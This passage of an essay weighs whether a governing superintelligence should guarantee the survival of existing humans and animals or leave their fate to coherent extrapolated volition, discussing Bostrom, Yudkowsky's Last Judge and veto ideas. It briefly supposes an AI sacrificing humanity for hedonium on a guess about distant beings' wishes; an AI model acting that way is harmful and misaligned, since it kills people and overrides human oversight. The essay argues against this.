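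This is not an argument for replacing us. Bostrom says an AI that is a good citizen might be free to use some of its resources for its own purposes, which could include looking after humans and animals. He also thinks having human values may make an AI a better neighbour, because those values are fairly easy to satisfy. For example, most of us would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

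But nobody knows what the host wants, or whether there is one. An AI that became convinced the host preferred hedonium might sacrifice us for beings that don't exist. Bostrom presents the idea as one consideration among many, and it seems a better reason to make an AI cooperative than to let it kill anyone based on a guess about what distant beings want.

### A fixed guarantee or a later decision

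The makers of a governing AI could guarantee the survival of existing humans and animals, or let the AI decide their future according to what people would want after further reflection. Yudkowsky prefers the second option. He refuses to write a bill of rights into coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) because he expects that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build their values into a superintelligence, which then promotes glorious deaths in battle forever, and we may be making mistakes just as serious.

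A guarantee can also fail by leaving something out. Yudkowsky mentions a story in which robots protect people from all harm but take away their freedom.

Leaving the decision open has its own risk, since Yudkowsky admits that nothing in CEV rules out a terrible result. As a possible safeguard, he suggests a Last Judge, a person who looks at the predicted future before the AI starts and answers only yes or no. But a judge from our time might reject a good future because it seemed disgusting. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800 would have hated much about the year 2000. Even many opponents of slavery would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people.

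The judge could do better with a narrower question, such as whether the AI would kill anyone now alive or alter them against their will. We know we object to both, even if we don't understand a future civilisation's tastes. But rejecting every future in which either happened would amount to a fixed guarantee for living people, so even Yudkowsky's approach may need such a guarantee to be safe.

His own reasoning also gives some support to a guarantee. He wants the AI to start from humanity's collective wishes because this could still lead to a system of individual rights later, whereas a system that began with fixed individual rights could never change. The same preference for reversible choices favours protecting people from the start, since extinction is permanent, and letting them lift the protection later if they freely choose to.

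Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should listen more carefully to "no" than to "yes". This would have a similar effect, since a fairly small number of people could block an irreversible change. He has doubts about making this a rule from the start, because it might also stop people from correcting the programmers' mistakes. The AI could limit this problem by applying the rule only to decisions that would end lives or species.

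A temporary guarantee is harder to design for wild animals. Most wild animals alive today will die within a few years, so protecting only them would leave almost none to protect by the time people decided. Protecting their descendants too would keep the choice open, but if the AI did nothing else, most of the animals born while people were deciding would die young.
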